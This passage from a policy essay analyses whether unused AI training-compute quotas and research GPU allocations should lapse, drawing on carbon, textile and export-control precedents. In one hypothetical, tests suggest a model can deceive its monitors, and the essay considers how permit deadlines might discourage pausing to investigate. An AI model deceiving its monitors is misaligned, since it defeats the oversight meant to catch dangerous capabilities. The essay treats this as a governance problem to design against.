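The owner's job may itself be holding chips that it isn't using. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a tool that reclaims them. When a new job can't find a free GPU, the tool looks for lower-priority jobs whose average use has been below a set level. It leaves recently started jobs alone for a grace period and stops as few of the others as it can. Unlike a yearly cut, it takes chips away only when another job is waiting. But it relies on measured utilisation, so a fake workload like those at Florida could defeat it.

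A public centre can get part of the same benefit from a low-priority queue, whose jobs use computing time nobody else wants. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, does not deduct low-priority jobs from a project's allocation. In the second quarter of 2026, one project used 74,898 units of computing, of which the centre deducted 70,204 from its allocation. Some of the difference may come from periods when the centre had suspended deductions for all jobs. Low-priority jobs help a group that is running short of hours make its remaining allocation last longer, without anyone having to decide whose award to cut.

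Centres could also reward groups for returning hours early. *Sharing research compute* suggests copying Google's travel budgets, in which staff who spent less than their limit earned points towards later upgrades. A project that gave back 40,000 hours in its third month might get priority for 10,000 the next year. But groups might ask for hours they didn't need just to return them. To prevent this, a centre could limit the credit to projects that had finished the work they promised. That rule would have rewarded the GlueX team for its faster software.

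Borrowed time is least useful for the largest jobs. A team that wants 2,000 chips for six weeks needs to know that nobody will recall them halfway through, and that many chips may never be idle at once. A run like that needs a firm reservation, and the centre still needs a rule for taking it back if the team isn't ready to start on the day.

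## Should a licensed training-run quota lapse if it is not used?

Training-run quotas have been proposed, but no government has issued one. A government that limits AI training because it considers training dangerous may be glad when a firm leaves part of its quota unused. Taking the unused part away would give the firm a reason to train. Grid connections do not raise this problem, because idle grid capacity helps nobody.

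### What the proposals would ration

Most proposals would create nothing that a firm could hoard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training any one model, with a federal database of all runs above 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and tracks AI chips to enforce the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also contains a draft agreement with a worldwide ceiling. A developer that stays far below such a ceiling doesn't reduce the amount of compute that others may use.

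Licensing need not create scarcity either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers that accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier (most advanced) models. According to the paper, few companies would be capable of such runs, and only once or twice a year. If every qualified developer can get a licence, an unused licence does not stop anyone else from training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four would require an authority's approval before training, while two would cap chip production. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules for reviewing models, so developers' inactivity during that period would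 be intended.

Some newer proposals cap how much of its compute a company may use to improve AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their illustration of a company today. Independent auditors would check the figures. On December 7, 2026, the California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would similarly cap the compute companies devote to AI systems that build better ones. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings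 and consider less burdensome options.

One company can't use another's unused share, so there is no point in hoarding it. But a company might hoard chips to make its own share larger. If switched-off chips count towards the total, a company with 100,000 chips can buy 20,000 more, leave them off, and devote 18,000 chips to capabilities research instead of 15,000. Larsen and Dean would have companies report idle compute as a separate category, which would at least reveal this hoarding.

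Firms can hoard in the ordinary sense when they draw on a common total. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in a given period, with tradable permits and auctions. The number of permits each developer needs would depend on a risk multiplier set with the help of independent evaluations. For example, a 20-unit run might need 15 permits if the developer had strong safeguards and 30 if it had weak ones.

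AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Its plan would ration new compute rather than training runs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a rule that each country's production of compute and robots can grow at most fourfold a year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* explains that companies would buy their permits before building anything, which makes the charge harder to evade than a later tax on what they own.

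### The withdrawn limits on chip exports

The closest legal precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which rationed chips. The Biden administration issued it on January 13, 2025, and it divided the world into three tiers. Bean explains in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that firms from top-tier countries, mostly close US allies, could buy advanced chips without limit, while middle-tier countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy only limited numbers.

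Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* describes the terms for companies that received special authorisation. A company based in the top tier had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power there and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company based in the middle tier was limited in each country to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

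The middle-tier ceilings applied to a running total, so unused allowance carried over. A company that had bought 60,000 chips by the end of 2025 could have bought another 210,000 the next year. It would have had no reason to rush an order to keep its allowance. But many chips could then have arrived at once, so a government worried about sudden growth would have needed a yearly limit as well.

Nobody found out how companies would have behaved under these limits, because the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on May 13, two days before it was due to take effect, and told its officials not to enforce it (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). In January 2026 the department adopted a different kind of limit for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To get a licence, an exporter had to limit its shipments of a chip to China to half its US shipments of that chip. Because this ratio is calculated separately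 for each product, an exporter that ships less than its limit allows does not reduce what others can ship.

### A hundred units, of which firms use sixty

Suppose a government caps training at 100 units of compute a year and issues permits for all of them. In the first year, firms use 60 units, and one large developer leaves the other 40 idle. In the second year, firms use every unit they can get.

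| What happens to the idle 40 | Used in year one | Used in year two | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lapse and the government reissues them at once | up to 100 | 100 | up to 200 |
| They lapse and the government retires them | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| The holder saves them | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The first row is optimistic because a large run takes months to prepare and carry out, so a unit the government recovers in November is almost useless that year. The government would have to ask holders in the spring whether they had the chips, data and staff for a run, and offer the unused units to others by summer.

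The danger from training probably depends on how much happens at once as well as on the total. Safety researchers and regulators need time to understand each generation of models, and 140 units in one year would give them more to examine at once than the cap was meant to allow. If only the total mattered, saving quota for later would be no worse than using it all on schedule. Carbon permits work roughly on this principle, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does similar damage whether a factory emits it this year or next.

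Saving would also let one developer attempt a much larger model. A firm that gets 25 units a year and saves them for three years can put 100 into a single run in the fourth. A government that allowed saving would therefore need a limit on each model as well as the yearly total.

How much a surge matters depends on how fast the cap grows. If the cap quadruples each year, as in *AI 2040*, the next year's cap would be 400 units, and the saved 40 would add only 10%. With a constant cap of 100 units, they would add 40%.

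Older quota systems have restricted the saving of unused quota. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which governed much of the world's textile trade from 1974 to 1994, generally let an exporting country carry over or borrow no more than 10% of its quota. In the example, that would limit the second year to 110 units. The European Union let polluters keep surplus carbon permits for later years, then created a reserve to take part of a very large surplus off the market. In 2023 it began cancelling permits held in the reserve above a set limit, so that firms that had emitted less than the cap allowed could not make up the whole difference later.

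That supports retiring unused quota, but there is a good argument against it. A government that sets the cap at 100 has presumably decided that 100 units of training are acceptable. If it then welcomes firms using only 60, it should explain why it did not set the cap at 60. The unused 40 are the units that a large developer chose to withhold, perhaps from a rival with better safeguards. The developer still has its existing models and customers, so the loss falls on everyone else.

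The argument depends on the cap being set well. Christoph acknowledges that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first and that their price crashed, even though emissions are much easier to relate to harm than compute is. Countries would also have to bargain over an international cap. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Negotiators might therefore settle on a cap that both countries would accept, even if neither thought it was safe.

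Still, if a cap is too high, that is a reason to lower it openly for every firm. If a government relies on permit holders to leave quota idle, the amount of training depends on which firms profit most from keeping others out. The government could instead let unused quota lapse and resell it only if the latest safety evidence supported the current cap. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that nobody has settled which conditions should determine when such limits are relaxed. Governments could use the same conditions to decide when to reissue lapsed quota.

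### Quotas that reward past use

The European Union has long charged importers of farm products for leaving licences unused. To get a licence for certain products, an importer pays a deposit and promises to import a stated quantity. It gets the deposit back if it imports within about 5% of that quantity, and loses a share of it if it imports much less. For many years, the rules reduced the loss for an importer that returned its licence early.

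A deposit like this discourages traders from applying for licences they don't expect to use, without making anyone import beef at a loss larger than the deposit. A training quota could work the same way if the deposit were smaller than the loss on a pointless run.

Textile quotas gave firms a stronger incentive to use their full allocation. Exporting places such as Hong Kong allocated quota largely based on firms' past exports. A firm that shipped too little one year could get less quota the next, so it had a reason to sell some shirts at a loss.

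Suppose a firm has a permit for 20 units that expires in December. A run would cost $400 million in chips and electricity and produce a model worth $350 million. If the permit simply expires, the firm would lose $50 million by training, so it leaves the permit unused. Now suppose that using the permit also earns the firm 20 free units next year, which it could sell for $10 million each. Training now brings a net gain of $150 million, but only because the government has paid for a frontier model that the firm didn't think was worth building.

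The expiry date therefore does less harm than a rule that bases next year's quota on this year's use. Haynesville gas drillers responded to a similar reward for use by drilling poor wells. A government that wanted restraint could let permits expire but give firms that used theirs no advantage in the next allocation.

Basing quotas on past use would also push every firm or country to race to build up a large record of use before the cap took effect. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a similar dispute over robots, because China has more of them than the United States. The United States would object to caps based on how many each country already had, while a cap per person would reduce China's lead. The United States is ahead in compute, so the two governments would probably swap arguments there.

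### Stopping a run to test the model

A deadline can also penalize caution. Suppose a firm has used 15 of its 20 units after nine months, when tests suggest that its model can deceive its monitors. The firm wants to pause for four months to investigate, but its permit expires in three. If it pauses, it would lose the last five units, worth $50 million, as well as four months of progress. A manager unsure about the test results would have a large financial reason to finish the run before investigating.

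Waiting periods would make the conflict worse. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should be able to automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The California bill would also make companies wait before using new models to train others. If a company received a one-year permit on the day it finished a model, and planned to use that model to develop the next one, a nine-month wait would leave it only three months to use the permit.

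The simplest remedy is to extend the quota's deadline by the length of any safety pause. Hoarders would then claim safety concerns to keep their quotas, just as developers of idle data centres can blame their electrical transformers. To limit this, the authority could restrict the extension to runs that were already well under way, and have an independent evaluator confirm the problem and review it every month. It could also forbid the developer to use the same chips for another frontier run during the pause. A firm that had never started a run could not claim the extension, because it would have no model to test. If a firm had started a small run just to qualify, it would have trouble persuading the evaluator that it needed a year to study it.

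Christoph's risk multiplier is another reason not to let permits lapse without compensation. Suppose a developer has permits for 20 units and plans a run that needs all of them. It then improves its security, and the authority lowers its multiplier so that the same run needs only 15. If the developer can sell the other five, it earns $50 million for its safety work. If they lapse, it earns nothing and would have done as well financially by keeping the weaker safeguards. The physics team that lost computing time after making its software faster had much the same complaint.

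### Ways to free quota without a duty to train

If a holding limit allowed each company and its affiliates a combined maximum of 25 of the 100 units, the large developer in the example could keep at most 25 idle instead of 40. The authority would not have to determine whether or why the company had trained, but it would need a related-party test like the one for mining claims. The limit would also prevent any company from carrying out a 40-unit run alone, which may be a drawback or a benefit depending on why the government capped training.

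Short permits limit how long anyone can keep a rival waiting. The authority could issue each permit for a named run, with a start date and enough time to finish, and give the holder no right to renew it. A firm whose chips arrived late would have to apply again, but it would compete on equal terms and would not need to invent a run to protect its place. Very short permits would discourage large projects, because few investors would buy chips for a two-year programme with only a six-month permit.

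An auction makes it expensive to leave permits idle, because the holder pays whether or not it trains a model. At $10 million a unit, 40 idle units cost $400 million. But once the firm has paid, it has no further reason to give the permits up. An incumbent may also outbid everyone to keep a rival from training, so an auction works better with a limit on how many permits one firm can hold. Another option is to charge each holder a fee based on a price it names and must accept from any buyer. This would suit long training runs badly, because a competitor could buy the permit halfway through.

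Refunds give the holder a further reason to return unused permits. The authority might refund 80% of the auction price for permits returned by the end of March, 50% for those returned by the end of June and nothing afterwards. The holder of the 40 idle units would get $320 million back in March, and the authority could offer the units to someone else, or withdraw them if it had lowered the cap. The holder would still keep them if it expected to lose more than $320 million to a new competitor. Free permits should earn no refund, because firms would otherwise apply for them just to collect it.

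Lifland and colleagues propose what amounts to a use requirement that doesn't oblige companies to train models. Companies would have to devote at least, for example, 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Because a company could fake the safety work, the proposal would require it to publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. Publication would also discourage companies from hiding work on more capable models in the safety share, because competitors could read it.

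### A bond for safety duties

A performance bond can be tied to following the rules instead of using the quota. A developer could pledge money that it would forfeit if it skipped a required test, hid the results, kept inspectors out or exceeded its quota. If it did none of these things, it would get the full bond back, even if it had trained nothing. Clean-up bonds on mines are useless against hoarding because they too are refundable without any use, but for AI developers this feature removes the pressure to train.

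Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a three-month test and releasing its model early, and the authority would catch it half the time. To deter this, the expected loss from forfeiting the bond has to exceed the gain, so the bond must be more than $300 million divided by 0.5, or $600 million. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to 90%, a bond of about $333 million would be enough.

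The authority should collect the bond when a developer fails to test or report, but never because a test found something alarming. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability would lose money by admitting it. The terms would also have to state that a developer can stop a run at any point without defaulting.

A bond of several hundred million dollars would favour the largest companies but would still be small next to the damage that many of these proposals are meant to prevent. A surety has to be able to pay the claim, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed both it and its customers. A safety bond could therefore make it unprofitable to skip a test, but the authority would still need the power to stop a run.

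### What a unit buys and who counts it

Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A firm that saves 40 units for two years can then do what would have taken 160 when it received them. This gives firms a strong reason to wait, and makes the later surge much larger than the number of saved permits would lead officials to expect. The authority could shrink saved permits at the same rate, so that 40 became 20 after one year and 10 after two. The cap would also have to shrink, from 100 to 50 to 25, to hold abilities steady. Officials don't know the rate in advance and would have to keep revising it.

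Falling requirements also make cheating easier. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would fail first at finding hidden computing. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government with inspectors and intelligence agencies could find many more. But the authority can't be certain that a firm reporting an unused quota has not trained a model elsewhere.

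A use requirement would make those reports less reliable. Under a plain cap, a firm has a reason to report less training than it did. If it also loses quota for doing too little, it has a reason to report more when it has been idle. Either way, its safest report is one that matches its quota. The authority would have to check for both under-reporting and over-reporting and, like computing centres, would have trouble telling real training from filler.

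Developers will also resist reporting in detail, because a rival could learn from the figures when the next model is coming. The authority could keep each firm's figures confidential and publish only totals, though with four or five firms a total doesn't hide much. Koopmanschap and Barten describe protocols that would let a developer prove what it had run without revealing the model. *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public, which would leave less to hide.

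A firm might also divide one run among several affiliates or sites so that each part stays below the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that limits on how many chips can work together will weaken as developers get better at training across separate clusters. It calls for authorities to add up compute across sites and over time. *Keep the Future Human* would count all the computation behind a finished model, including later training on top of an existing model and the training of any larger model used to teach it. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations and its affiliate added 3 × 10²⁶, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, which exceeds the example limit. The authority can add the two stages together only if it knows about both, and the affiliate may be in a country that has not joined the agreement.
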